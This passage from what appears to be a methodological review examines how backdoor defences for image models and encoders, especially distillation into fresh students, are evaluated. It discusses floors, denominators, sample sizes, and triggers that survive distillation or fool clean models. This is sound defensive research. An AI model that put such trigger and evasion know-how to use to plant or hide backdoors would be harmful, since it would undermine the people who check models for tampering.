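| *BadNets* | Falling (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| *BadNets* | Constant (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign of the effect followed the schedule in both directions for all 44 seeds. The effect also appeared with BPP, on a second dataset, on a different network and in another toolkit. On the poisoned WaNet models, the apparent gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero.

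Someone who receives an under-trained model does gain accuracy from the defence, but the gain has nothing to do with the backdoor, because models without one gain too. Of the 48 defence papers that the researchers read in full, two claimed that their defence did not reduce accuracy, and the claim depended on these under-trained models. One of them, for a defence called TSBD, reported an average accuracy of 91.34% before the defence and 91.70% after it. When Xu and colleagues ran the TSBD code on never-poisoned twins, it raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the constant learning rate and lowered it by 2.59 points with the falling one.

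An independent set of results partly fits this account. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) trained all their backdoored models with a falling learning rate. None of the nine defences they compared raised the WaNet model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but four raised it by one to two points on German traffic signs. A proper learning-rate schedule therefore doesn't rule out gains of this kind, and an evaluator who sees one should run the twin before explaining it.

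### A matching twin for a fresh student

None of the eight defences in the *TARE* experiments distils into a fresh student. Seven edit the weights of an existing model, and ABL trains a new one on the poisoned data. Their costs therefore don't carry over, but the control does:

1. Train a second teacher by the suspect's recipe, with every poisoned example replaced by its unmodified original. Keep the seed, the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule.
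2. Check that the trigger doesn't work on this teacher.
3. If the defence repairs the suspect before distilling from it, repair the clean teacher in the same way.
4. Distil each teacher into a student, using the same starting weights, transfer set, loss and number of epochs for both.
5. Report the accuracy of both teachers and both students, and repeat the whole procedure with several seeds.

The problem of under-trained suspects may well be worse for fresh students, whose accuracy depends heavily on their own network, the transfer set and how long they train. If the suspect is poor, the student may come close to its accuracy or even exceed it, and the defence will appear to reduce accuracy little or not at all. Nobody has tested this with twins. But the student also learns from the suspect's answers, so a poor suspect may lower the student's accuracy too.

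Both students need the same rule for choosing settings, and a real defender must be able to follow it. BackdoorBench's version of ANP sets the amount of pruning using the attack success rate on triggered test images, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. When Xu and colleagues used a rule based on clean accuracy alone, the *BadNets* twin's loss of clean accuracy rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. It is easy to make the same mistake in distillation by picking the temperature or stopping point that gives the lowest attack success rate.

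The transfer set also needs to be drawn independently of the poisoned images. In an early version of their experiments, the researchers accidentally used one random sequence to choose both the images that the attacker poisoned and the clean images that the defender received. The defender therefore trained on the same images the attacker had poisoned, but without the triggers and with the correct labels. After the researchers fixed this, successful removals fell from 47 out of 48 to 37.

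An evaluator who receives a suspect model usually can't rebuild its training data without the poison, and so can't train its clean twin. An independently trained clean model with the same architecture and recipe can stand in for the twin. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, SAU and Neural Attention Distillation, using the stand-in changed the measured loss of clean accuracy by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For the other four defences, whose results vary more from run to run, the change was 1.58 to 6.79 points. Nobody has published the figure for fresh students, but an evaluator can estimate it by distilling two or three clean teachers and comparing the students' clean accuracy. If the students differ by a point, a comparison with the stand-in can't establish a loss of half a point.

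### Why accuracy needs a floor

A badly damaged model can pass a test that measures only attack success. Suppose a defence damages a ten-class model so badly that it labels every image "truck". The model is right on 10% of a balanced test set, but if the attacker's target is "aeroplane", the attack success rate is zero, lower than for most clean models.

Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed when the attack success rate was 5% or less, and an early version of their ANP code produced models that met this test with only 10% accuracy. They added a utility floor, under which a low attack success rate counts only if the model's accuracy is no more than 20 points below its accuracy before the defence. In their larger comparison of defences, this floor disqualified 48 runs of a single pruning method, RNP.

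A floor that low catches a collapse but not a bad bargain. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, compared five ways of removing backdoors, averaged over four image datasets. Their own method, LoRAcle, guesses the target class and then repairs the model by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. The averages cover only models whose target class it had guessed correctly:

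| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 54.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 12.7% | 64.5% |
| LoRAcle | 19.9% | 78.2% |
| ANP | 32.2% | 76.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 32.6% | 72.6% |

The two defences with the lowest attack success rates in the table also have the lowest accuracy. Arazzi and Nocera describe both as distillation baselines, but I-BAU does not use distillation and neither defence trains a fresh student. The table is therefore useful only as a warning about how to interpret low attack success rates.

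They also ran the defences on clean CIFAR-10 models. I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation lowered these models' accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average, and one model fell below 10%. Most of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from the defence itself, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the BackdoorBench experiments, however, Neural Attention Distillation lowered a clean twin's accuracy by only 0.33 points. Both groups gave it clean data equal to 5% of the training set, so the difference must come from the networks or the settings. The accuracy loss depends on the implementation, so an evaluator can't take the figure from another paper that used a defence of the same name.

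The amount of clean data matters just as much. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to models with no backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A reported drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the transfer set.

For a fresh student, the clean accuracy of the model trained without a teacher is a second minimum. If the distilled student is less accurate than that model, the defender would do better to ignore the suspect teacher. The evaluator should use whichever minimum is higher, and set it before looking at any attack success rates.

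Overall accuracy can still hide damage to one class. For example, a ten-class model that was 93% accurate on every class might stop predicting "aeroplane", the attacker's target. Its attack success rate would be zero and it would misclassify every real aeroplane, but its overall accuracy would still be about 84%, well above a floor of 73%. Reporting accuracy separately for the target class would reveal the problem.

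### Combining the two numbers in one score

Many papers merge accuracy and attack success so that they can rank defences. BackdoorBench's version is the defence effectiveness rating, with all rates written as fractions:

rating = ½ · [ max(0, drop in attack success rate) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1 ]

A perfect defence scores 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The balanced score, which Han and colleagues use in their study of distilled encoders, needs only the model after the defence:

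balanced score = ½ · accuracy + ½ · log₂(2 − attack success rate)

The logarithm is 1 when the attack never works and 0 when it always does.

Take a suspect with 93% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, and suppose the defence turns it into the model that always answers "truck". The drop in attack success is 1.00 and the drop in accuracy is 0.83, so the rating is ½ · (1.00 − 0.83 + 1) = 0.585. The balanced score is ½ · 0.10 + ½ · log₂ 2 = 0.550. The table adds some other outcomes for the same suspect:

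| Model | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Rating | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, no defence | 93% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| Always answers "truck" | 10% | 0% | 0.585 | 0.550 |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Always answers with the target class | 10% | 100% | 0.085 | 0.050 |
| Never answers with the target class | 83.7% | 0% | 0.954 | 0.919 |
| Successful defence | 91% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.944 |

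Both scores rank the useless "truck" model above the suspect. They also can't distinguish it from a model that keeps its 93% accuracy but still responds to the trigger 83% of the time, since both models have a rating of 0.585. The model that can't recognise an aeroplane comes within about 0.03 of the successful defence on either score.

A ruined model can get a very low rating instead of a middling one if it ends up predicting the attacker's target class for nearly every input. In one comparison by Iwahana and colleagues, a pruning defence left a WaNet model with 10.23% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, for a rating of 0.084. Higher ratings can be more misleading. On a dataset with 200 classes, the same defence cut a model's accuracy from 61.98% to 35.09% and its attack success rate to 0.25%. The model was rated 0.864 despite losing over two fifths of its accuracy.

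The rating also ignores gains in accuracy, because its max(0, …) term counts them as zero. Accuracy rose after the defence in 13 of the 15 BackdoorBench leaderboard results that Xu and colleagues checked for the three under-trained attacks, and in none of 25 for properly trained models. A reader who sees only the rating can't see this rise, which is a clue that something was wrong with the model's training.

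The balanced score has a different weakness: because of its logarithm, it gives less credit for reducing the attack success rate when that rate is already low. Lowering the rate from 100% to 90% adds 0.069 to the score, while lowering it from 10% to 0% adds only 0.037. Below about 56%, a one-point gain in accuracy raises the score more than a one-point drop in attack success. A student with 93% accuracy and a 5% attack success rate therefore scores higher than one with 91% accuracy and a 3% rate, although the second retains less of the backdoor behaviour.

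## Measuring attack success: denominators, baselines and sample size

An attack success rate of 10% can come from a student with no backdoor, or from one whose backdoor still works on hundreds of test images. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know which images the evaluator counted and the rate for a never-poisoned model on the same images.

### Which images count

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the target class is "aeroplane", and the evaluator adds the trigger to every image. The trigger doesn't affect the predictions of a student without a backdoor. If that student classifies 90% of each class correctly and its errors are spread evenly, each of the nine wrong labels gets about 1.1% of a class. The student therefore predicts "aeroplane" for 900 of the 1,000 aeroplane images and 100 of the 9,000 other images.

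If the evaluator includes the aeroplanes, the attack success rate is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. Without them it is 100 / 9,000, or 1.1%. The whole difference comes from aeroplanes that the student recognised, which are no success for the attacker. For K classes of equal size:

rate with target-class images = h / K + (1 − 1/K) · rate without them

Here h is the share of triggered target-class images that the model still labels correctly. If the target class is aeroplane and the evaluator includes aeroplane images, a ten-class student that still recognises 90% of them with the trigger added has an attack success rate of at least 9%. So if a paper reports 3% for a ten-class model, either the evaluator left out the target class or the model has largely stopped recognising triggered images of that class. With 200 classes the choice hardly matters, because the target class adds at most half a percentage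 point.

Papers differ on which images they count when measuring attack success. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) removes all target-class images first, "to avoid errors". *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the rate as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, without specifying whether those inputs include target-class images. Yan and colleagues are stricter and count only non-target images that the model classified correctly before they added the trigger. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts non-target images that the unaltered model did not already assign to the target class, but divides by the whole test set.

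The table applies all four rules to the student above and to a second student with a weak backdoor. The second student classifies a random tenth of all triggered images as "aeroplane" and otherwise behaves like the first.

| Images counted | No backdoor | Weak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| All triggered images | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Non-target images | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| Non-target images classified correctly without the trigger | 0% | 10.0% |
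| Non-target images newly sent to the target, divided by all images | 0% | 8.9% |

A reported 10% is therefore what a clean student scores when all images count, but what a backdoored student scores under Yan and colleagues' rule. The rule's advantage is that a student that ignores the trigger scores exactly zero. But less accurate students are tested on fewer and easier images, which makes students hard to compare. With ten equal classes, dividing by the whole test set limits even an attack that never fails to 90%. Counting all non-target images is the simplest choice, and evaluators can make the denominator clear by also giving the raw numbers, such as 990 of 9,000.

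The definition of a success can also vary. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) accepts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, which lowers the attack success rate for a less confident model. For language models, Sumit and colleagues count a response as a success only if it begins with the exact 12-to-14-token refusal that the attacker trained. Ignoring case, spacing and punctuation made almost no difference to their comparisons of teachers and students, but a student that had learned to refuse in different words would still score zero.

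### Where the other triggered images go

A model that doesn't assign a triggered image to the target class can still misclassify it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls the same measure recovery accuracy.

Two students can have the same attack success rate but differ in how often they classify triggered inputs correctly. Suppose each mislabels 2% of stop signs bearing a yellow square, the trigger, as speed-limit signs. The first correctly labels 93% of the marked signs, while the second correctly labels only 40% and calls most of the rest warning signs. A car that relies on the second student will miss more than half of the marked stop signs. The trigger still causes that student to make mistakes, although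 the attacker no longer controls which ones.

Wu and colleagues note that attack success and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%. This holds only if the evaluator leaves out the target class. Otherwise, correctly labelled images of that class count towards both, and a perfect ten-class model would reach a total of 110%.

They treat the gap between this sum and 100% as a sign of poor recovery. The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew from German traffic signs (43 classes) to CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), so they conclude that recovery gets harder with more classes. But much of the gap may be ordinary classification error. One of their networks, trained normally on clean data, reached only 70.97% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so even complete recovery would leave gaps of roughly 29 and 42 points.

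It is better to compare a student's accuracy on triggered images with its accuracy on the same images without the trigger. A trigger patch can cover part of the object, so some drop in accuracy is normal even without a backdoor. Making the same comparison on a never-poisoned model shows how large that drop is.

### The floor

The 1.1% in the example is based on the assumptions that errors are evenly spread across classes and that the trigger has no effect on a clean model. Real classifiers confuse cars with trucks far more often than with frogs, and some triggers make a model more likely to predict the target class even if it was never trained on them. The evaluator therefore has to measure the baseline attack success rate by running the same triggered images through a never-poisoned model. For a fresh student, that model is a student distilled in the same way from the never-poisoned teacher.

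For simple triggers the floor is usually low. The CIFAR-10 twins that passed the 5% limit set by Xu and colleagues scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, found a much wider range. They optimised each trigger to push images from one class to another, then tested the same triggered images on clean and backdoored models. These are some of their averages over ten random seeds:

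| Network | Class change | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer | Car to truck | 91% | 95% |
| ResNet18 | Basophil to eosinophil (white blood cells) | 19% | 96% |
| Vision Transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% |

The baseline attack success rate for the blood cells is 19% on one network and zero on the other, so an evaluator can't reuse a baseline measured on a different architecture. For cars and trucks, the 95% rate does not prove there is a backdoor, because the clean model scores 91% and the margins of error overlap.

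A low attack success rate can still reflect a real backdoor if the floor is even lower. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student on text sampled from their French-answering teacher. It answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with a female name and on 0.0% of the others. Two checkpoints earlier, the rate for prompts with a female name had been 17.0%. Both 8.5% and 17.0% would count as a successful defence under the fixed thresholds some papers use, which ignore the floor. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), for instance, calls a defence successful if the attack success rate is under 20%.

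The 2017 data-poisoning paper included a related control, the "attack success rate with a wrong key", which is measured by applying a different trigger to the same backdoored model and should be 0%. Control strings serve the same purpose for language models. An evaluation needs both this control and the floor, because the control shows whether the model reacts to anything unusual, while the floor shows whether the trigger works on a model without a backdoor.

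### Triggers that fool clean models

The floor matters most for claims that a backdoor has survived distillation. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, argue that some of the best-known triggers behind such claims are really adversarial patterns. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes an ordinary classifier misclassify most images when added to them. It exploits weaknesses that normal training leaves behind, so it needs no poisoning. If an attacker's trigger is such a pattern, it will work on the student whether or not the student inherited a backdoor.

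They tested this with ADBA, an early attack designed to survive distillation. They applied its trigger to a never-poisoned teacher and to students distilled from that teacher, using three student networks and three distillation methods. They then did the same with backdoored teachers, and repeated everything with their own trigger, designed to have little effect on clean models. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 classes from the ImageNet collection of photographs.

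| Trigger | Dataset | Clean teacher | Clean teacher's students | Backdoored teacher's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 85.4–97.0% | 89.8–96.8% |
| ADBA | ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 0.8–1.4% | 53.8–96.0% |
| Weak trigger | CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 3.4–4.5% | 60.8–99.9% |
| Weak trigger | ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 2.3–4.0% | 69.7–98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger had a slightly higher average attack success rate on the clean students (94.3%) than on the backdoored teacher's students (92.7%). The backdoored teacher's students may have inherited a backdoor, but this success rate is not evidence that they did. When Wang and Zhao gradually weakened the trigger until it had no effect on the clean teacher, the success rate on the backdoored teacher's students fell from about 90% to between 7% and 19%.

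A floor this high also ruins the trigger as a test of defences. If a backdoor works on a share b of the images that a clean model would not already send to the target, then:

attack success rate = floor + (1 − floor) · b

If the measured attack success rate is already 94% without a backdoor, a backdoor that works on half of the remaining images raises it only to 97%. A perfect defence would lower the rate only to 94%, so it would appear to have failed completely.

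On ImageNet-50, the students that matched the backdoored teacher's internal features had attack success rates of 93% to 96%, far above the floor of about 1%, so something did pass from teacher to student. But the backdoored teacher's accuracy was only 27%, against 74% for the clean one, and these students' clean accuracy was 14% to 20%. Adding the trigger raised the target class's probability by only 9 to 11 points, so the students must have been choosing that class for most images even without the trigger. An evaluator can catch this by also reporting how often the student assigns untriggered non-target images to the target class.

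Wang and Zhao make a similar case against SCAR, a newer attack whose trigger is supposed to have no effect in the teacher but work in the student. In their simplified version, the students' success rate passed 50% only with triggers strong enough to fool a clean teacher most of the time. Neither this result nor the ADBA one tests the original code, because they reimplemented ADBA and left out the most compute-intensive part of SCAR. That weakens their conclusions about these two attacks, but testing the trigger on a clean teacher is still the right control for any trigger.

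The floor also makes their own attack more convincing. Their weak trigger almost never worked on clean students but usually worked on students of the backdoored teacher, most of which lost less than three points of clean accuracy. Even a plain white patch, the kind of simple trigger that distillation ought to remove, succeeded 75% to 91% of the time on students trained on clean images with a different architecture from the teacher's. The same patch barely affected the clean teacher. The floor therefore rules out some reported cases of inheritance and confirms others.

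### How many images and how many training runs

An attack success rate of zero still leaves room for a backdoor. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for large n but useless for very small n, where the evaluator should use the exact formula.

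| Trials, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% |

This matters little for standard image test sets, which are large, but tests of language models are often much smaller. Sumit and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 120 instructions. Those 960 responses would give a bound of 0.3% if they were independent. They probably aren't, because an instruction that fails to set off the backdoor once is likely to fail again, so it is safer to use 2.5%, the bound for 120 independent responses.

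The researchers calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling the 120 instructions, which is sensible for most rates. This method does not work when the observed rate is zero, because every resample then contains only failures and the margin of error comes out as zero. An evaluator who sees no successes should use the formula instead.

Telling a student apart from the floor requires many test images when the gap is small. Suppose the student scores 1.5% and the floor is 1.1%. With 9,000 images for each model, the difference is a little over twice its standard error. With 1,000 images each, it is less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

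Testing more images can't make up for too few training runs. If an evaluator distils three students and finds no backdoor in any of them, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of runs that would leave one. The bound is this high because, even if 60% of runs left a backdoor, three in a row without one would still happen about 6% of the time. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 runs with no backdoor in any of them, and getting below 5% takes 59.

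Results vary between runs in practice. Xu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate of *BadNets* models to 5% or less in eight of eleven runs. If that is its true success rate, an evaluator who stopped after three runs would have a 38% chance of seeing it work every time. Results also vary between set-ups. Fine-tuning succeeded in all eleven runs in BackdoorBench but in only one of eight in Xu and colleagues' own set-up, where it left an average attack success rate of 37%. Repeating runs in one set-up therefore gives a bound for that set-up only.

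Distillation also adds variation. In one group of Sumit and colleagues' models, results varied more among three students of the same teacher than between different teachers. Each run should also be reported separately, because attack success rates of 0%, 0% and 60% average to 20%, which matches none of the three students.

### What a low average hides

The attack success rate is an average over inputs, but an attacker may need only one input that works. If each input succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in m tries is:

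1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Even if a student's attack success rate is only 2%, an attacker with 100 candidate images has an 87% chance that at least one will work. For a never-poisoned model with a floor of 1.1%, the chance is 67%. Most of the attacker's chance therefore comes from the model's ordinary mistakes, and 87% is not in itself a sign of a backdoor. The backdoor may have added the remaining 20 points.

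No successes in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate of 0.3%, which would still give the attacker a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the trigger always works on a certain 2% of images and never on the rest. An attacker who can choose among 100 unrelated images does as well as the formula predicts, but one who must use a particular photograph and can only crop or brighten it may fail every time. The attacker also needs a model to test the candidates on. Someone who supplied the suspect model can try them on a private copy, but the defender's fresh student is a different model, so the attacker must either query it or train a similar student and hope the results carry over.

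The attack success rate also does not measure how close the failed inputs came to the target. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, found that a model with a low attack success rate can retain a bias towards the attacker's target, which only a separate test for silent backdoors would reveal.

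## Varying the target class, the trigger size and the architecture

A low attack success rate from one experiment shows that distillation worked on one backdoor in one network. To see whether the result generalizes, evaluators repeat the experiment with one setting changed. They change the target class because the same attack can work much better with some classes than with others, so the first choice may have been lucky. They change the trigger size to check that the defence doesn't only remove weak backdoors, since models usually learn a large patch more easily than a small one. They change the architecture to check that the result doesn't depend on the layers of one network.

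### One evaluation, line by line

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the trigger size, the architecture and the attack, but not the target class, in *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder*. The study is one of the few that compare fresh students with an inherited-weight student under the same conditions. It also appeared as *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, and its versions differ in places.

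An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Users download a published encoder and train a small classifier on its features for a task of their own, so a backdoor in the encoder can reach classifiers that the attacker never touched. Han and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-18 encoder trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels, and backdoor it with one of two attacks. In BadEncoder, the attacker modifies the encoder until triggered images get nearly the same features as a picture from the target class. In BASSL, the attacker only poisons the images on which the encoder trains.
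2. Repair a copy of the encoder, by fine-tuning or one of three other methods, and use it as the teacher.
3. Distil the teacher into a student of the same architecture by matching attention maps at every layer, using 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images.
4. Train a classifier on the student's features for each of three tasks: German traffic signs, digits from house numbers (SVHN) and photographs in ten classes (STL10). Measure clean accuracy and attack success on these classifiers.

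The experiments included three kinds of student. The inherited-weight student is the backdoored encoder itself. The random student starts from random weights, and so does the warm-up student, which then trains on the clean images alone before distillation begins. The random and warm-up students are both fresh, although they copy the teacher's internal attention as well as its final features.

These are the results with the fine-tuned teacher, averaged over the three tasks:

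| Encoder | Accuracy, BadEncoder | Attack success, BadEncoder | Accuracy, BASSL | Attack success, BASSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 75.9% | 99.2% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 68.0% | 21.6% | 69.8% | 13.9% |
| Inherited-weight student | 69.6% | 27.5% | 70.7% | 9.3% |
| Random student | 70.2% | 17.5% | 69.5% | 5.9% |
| Warm-up student | 68.8% | 15.3% | 70.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the drop in attack success came from fine-tuning the teacher, before any distillation. Against BadEncoder, the inherited-weight student had a higher attack success rate than its teacher on all three tasks. The fresh students' rates averaged a few points below the teacher's. The study measures what distillation adds once the teacher has been repaired, which is much less than the drop from 99% suggests. It doesn't test distillation from the suspect model before fine-tuning.

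Han and colleagues recommend the warm-up student because, they say, the random student loses too much accuracy, but in the table the two are about equally accurate. A difference appears only when the averages include the three other kinds of teacher, and only on traffic signs, where the random student's accuracy fell as low as 19.46%. On the other two tasks, the random students were slightly more accurate than the warm-up students. The paper also gives the random student's average loss of accuracy as 6.05 points, but the figures in its tables average 11.05. A defender with a good teacher seems to have little need for the warm-up, except perhaps on traffic signs.

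Some cells are probably copying errors. On traffic signs, the random student with a fine-tuned teacher has 70.64% accuracy and 5.63% attack success, exactly the same as the warm-up student with a fine-pruned teacher. Two other pairs of supposedly different experiments match to the second decimal on both measures. With more than 12,000 test images, three such matches are very unlikely to happen by chance.

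### Where the headline figures come from

Han and colleagues summarise their main result as a drop in attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%, with a 6.35% loss of accuracy, but the two attack success rates cover different sets of experiments.

The 80.87% is an average over both attacks:

(99.73 + 62.01) / 2 = 80.87

One of the tables mistakenly lists 99.73 as BadEncoder's average over the three tasks, when it is the rate for STL10 alone. The three rates average 99.17, which would make the starting figure 80.59%.

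The 27.51% covers only BadEncoder, and only the inherited-weight student:

(6.44 + 51.71 + 24.37) / 3 = 27.51

The 6.35-point loss of accuracy comes from the same three classifiers. When both rates cover the same experiments, the inherited-weight student's attack success falls from 99.2% to 27.5% against BadEncoder, or from 80.6% to 18.4% over both attacks. Comparing rates from different experiments therefore makes the defence look worse than it was. Over both attacks, the fresh students have even lower final attack success, at 11.7% (random) and 12.1% (warm-up).

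The study has similar mismatches elsewhere. In one summary, warm-up students reduce attack success from 62.01% to 13.15%, but the starting rate covers only BASSL, while the final rate averages both attacks and all four teachers. One version also reports a reduction of 60.65 points for the main experiment, which appears to be the suspect's average accuracy (75.92%) minus the warm-up student's attack success rate (15.27%).

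It is a mistake to cite 27.51% as the result of distilling into a fresh student, because that figure comes from a different student. A reader can catch this kind of error in a few minutes by recomputing the averages from the individual cells.

### Which residual rates are only the floor

Han and colleagues calculate attack success rate over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class, so even a perfect student would have a rate above zero. How much this matters depends on how common the target class is and how often a clean classifier predicts it.

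Han and colleagues don't report a floor for these experiments, but Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) measured one in *BadEncoder*, the paper that introduced the attack, using classifiers built on a clean encoder. Their target classes were "priority" for traffic signs, the digit one for house numbers and "truck" for STL10. Han and colleagues' accuracy and attack success figures for the undefended encoders match those in *BadEncoder* to the second decimal on all three tasks. The two papers almost certainly evaluated the same encoders and target classes, so the floors should apply at least roughly.

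| Task | Clean encoder (floor) | Inherited-weight student | Random student | Warm-up student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| House numbers | 37.5% | 51.7% | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| STL10 | 10.4% | 24.4% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| Average | 16.9% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 15.3% |

The fresh students' average attack success rates are about the same as the floor, which is the rate for a classifier with no backdoor. On house numbers, the random student's rate is 35%, and the floor is 37.5%. Han and colleagues attribute the high rates on this task to the distracting digits beside the one to be read. Jia, Liu and Gong give a simpler explanation for their high floor, that the digit one is the most common class in the dataset.

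The inherited-weight student is about 14 points above the floor on both house numbers and STL10, so it probably kept part of the backdoor. This is the clearest evidence in the study that inheriting weights matters, but it is hard to see in the published averages because the floor accounts for most of each average.

The traffic-sign results are harder to interpret. All three students score above 2.8%, but the floor varies with the encoder. Across four clean encoders, the floor ranged from 1.7% to 5.5% for the same traffic sign and from 20.8% to 46.1% for the digit one. The right floor for a fresh student would come from a clean encoder distilled in the same way. Without it, a gap of two or three points means little.

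BASSL's attack success rates on STL10 also look close to a clean classifier's, which would be about 10% if the target is one of ten equally common classes. The rates for all twelve combinations of three students and four teachers lie between 10.7% and 13.8%. If the backdoor had survived in some combinations, the rates would probably vary more.

An attack success rate can also be suspiciously low. Against BadEncoder on STL10, the warm-up student with a fine-pruned teacher had a rate of 1.81%, apparently the best result on that task. Trucks, the target class, make up about a tenth of the test images, so the classifier recognised at most 18% of the trucks with the trigger, although its overall accuracy on clean images was 70.55%. Either the figure is a misprint or the trigger still affects the classifier's output, for example by pushing images towards a different class.

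BadEncoder ties the trigger to a reference picture of the target class. The BadEncoder paper reports that the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with one picture of a truck but only 0.23% with another, because the classifier misclassified the second picture. Triggered images presumably went to whatever class the classifier assigned to that picture. An evaluator who counted only triggered images classified as "truck" would conclude that this model had no backdoor.

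### Trigger size

Han and colleagues tested white squares of four sizes, covering about 1%, 2%, 10% and 22% of a 32 × 32 pixel image.

The paper reports that distillation completely removed the backdoor with the 10 × 10 square trigger. With the 15 × 15 square, attack success after distillation was 36.27% on STL10 but only 1.36% on traffic signs. The paper suggests that such a large trigger makes the backdoor on STL10 too strong to remove, and that traffic signs are an easier task. One version of the paper gives the result for the 10 × 10 square as 5.06%, the same as the warm-up student's result on traffic signs, so this comparison of trigger sizes probably concerns a fresh student.

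The 36.27% may overstate the surviving backdoor. The white square covers a fifth of the picture and hides much of the object, so a clean classifier might also call many of these images trucks. The floor of 10.4% was measured with the 10 × 10 square and may be too low for the larger one. If 10.4% were the right floor, the backdoor would be working on about 29% of the images that a clean model would not assign to the target class. Testing a clean student on images with the 15 × 15 square would show how much of the 36.27% is due to the backdoor.

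The attack may never have worked with the smallest triggers. Jia, Liu and Gong found that when the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, BadEncoder needs a square of at least 10 × 10 pixels for traffic signs and 5 × 5 for STL10. The 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 squares on traffic signs and the 3 × 3 square on STL10 are below those limits. Han and colleagues' chart shows only the rates after distillation, so a low bar in these three cases could mean either that the defence removed a backdoor or that the backdoor barely worked before distillation. The other five of the eight combinations are real tests of the defence.

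Changing the trigger size can also mean two different experiments, and a student can pass either one and fail the other. An evaluator can train a new backdoor for each size, which tests whether the defence removes stronger backdoors. Or the evaluator can keep one defended model and enlarge the trigger only at test time, which tests whether a weakened backdoor remains. Yan and colleagues ran the second experiment by pasting the patch nine times.

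### Architecture

The architecture sweep covers three networks from one family, which differ mainly in depth:

| Network | Accuracy before | Attack success before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.78% | 99.76% | 71.92% | 24.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.41% | 99.86% | 70.36% | 10.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.71% | 99.99% | 72.41% | 12.27% |

The ResNet-18 results after distillation are the same as those of the inherited-weight student on STL10 in the main experiment. The whole sweep therefore probably used students that started with the suspect's weights, so it is not evidence about fresh students. The figures before distillation don't match the main experiment, where the same student started from an encoder with 76.18% accuracy and 99.73% attack success, so the row may combine two different encoders.

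These results are weak evidence for Han and colleagues' conclusion that distillation works better on deeper networks because more layers give more attention maps to match. ResNet-50 is deeper than ResNet-34 but has a higher attack success rate. Both are within two points of the 10.4% floor, so the difference between them may not be meaningful. Only ResNet-18 differs much from the other two, and that gap could easily arise by chance with a single run of each network.

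They also trained the encoder with three different methods of learning features from unlabelled images. Attack success after distillation was 24.37% with SimCLR, 26.83% with MoCo-v2 and 22.95% with BYOL. The SimCLR result is again from the student with inherited weights. For that kind of student, the training method seems to matter little.

A fresh student, unlike one that inherits the suspect's weights, can have a different architecture from the suspect. An evaluator should therefore vary the two architectures separately, changing the suspect's to see whether some networks have backdoors that are easier to pass on, and the student's to see whether inheritance depends on the two networks being alike. A mismatch may not protect the student, since Wang and Zhao's white-patch backdoor passed to students whose architecture differed from the teacher's.

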